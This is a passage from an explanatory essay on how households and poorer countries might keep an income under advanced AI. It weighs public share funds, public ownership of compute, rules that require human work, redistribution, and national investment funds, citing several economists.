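Imas worries that people who live on government payments depend on whoever wins the next election. Shares would give them a property right instead, which is harder to take away, though Mowshowitz's doubts about property rights also apply to shares. But at a 5% return, a person needs $240,000 in shares to receive $12,000 a year, and someone who loses their job six months from now can't wait for a fund to grow that large. If AI raised returns to 20%, $60,000 would be enough.

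Somebody also has to choose which shares the fund buys. Patel asks what happens if the fund buys Anthropic and an unknown robotics company takes over the market. Buying a little of every company avoids this, but only for companies that sell shares to the public. Trammell suggests that the government raise money with a broad tax and buy shares at market prices, which would spread ownership without seizing any particular company. Poor households might also sell their shares and have nothing left to live on. Trammell and Patel consider limits on how much people may spend, which would make the shares more like a pension.

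Public ownership of compute is also a concentrated bet. Luduvice and Pinheiro value the stock of AI hardware at $625 billion in 2024, or about $1,800 per American. Even if the government had owned all of it and earned 10% after depreciation, each person would have received about $180 a year. At a depreciation rate of 30%, the government would also have had to spend nearly $190 billion a year to keep the stock from shrinking. Public ownership could pay much more after years of growth if compute is still scarce by then. The stronger reason for it may be that a government that owns data centres can decide who uses them, though this helps households only if the government is accountable to them.

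### Requiring human work

A rule that requires people to work on a task gives them an income without a tax. Suppose the law requires a lawyer to spend an hour on each of 10,000 AI contract reviews, at $300 an hour, and the hour improves nothing. Clients pay $3 million, and the lawyers give up 10,000 hours. If the government instead taxed the clients $3 million and gave the money to the lawyers, the lawyers would have the same income and keep their time.

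The rule compares better with a transfer if the check catches expensive errors, or if the transfer would never pass. Workers whom the law makes necessary can also strike, which people who receive a payment cannot do, so the rule preserves some of the influence that Drago and Laine expect people to lose. Lawyers would keep that influence, but shop assistants, whose jobs no law protects, would not. Ide and Talamàs's model is more favourable to such rules. In it, keeping AI from working alone helps the least knowledgeable people, though it also leaves compute idle and lowers output.

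Redistribution might become easier to defend. Governments now limit taxes on high earners partly so that people keep working hard, and that reason wouldn't apply to work done by robots. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* suggests that full automation could lead to so much redistribution that income inequality shrinks.

### Households in poorer countries

Nearly all these remedies apply only within a single country. For the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of underused labour and could import the machines and methods to make it productive. If machines no longer need that labour, Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or end, with each country's income depending on the capital it already has. Natural resources would not make up for this, because even if the poorest countries owned all of the world's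 resources, they would earn only about 5% of world income from them. Foreigners also own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

Trammell advises poor countries to buy into the AI economy soon, either through a national fund or by helping citizens buy shares. A small sum could grow quickly if returns are high. At 30% a year, $100 becomes nearly $1,400 in ten years, compared with $163 at 5%. Training people to use AI would still be worthwhile in case progress is slow.

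How much such countries need to own depends on who ends up with the profits. Imas compares AI with electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and firms that used it, and with social media, where the platforms kept much of the money. If AI resembles electricity, open-weight models would give Nigerian firms the same tools as everyone else within months, and an ordinary index fund would capture most of the gains. If it resembles social media, a country would need shares in a few particular companies, some of which it might not be able to buy.
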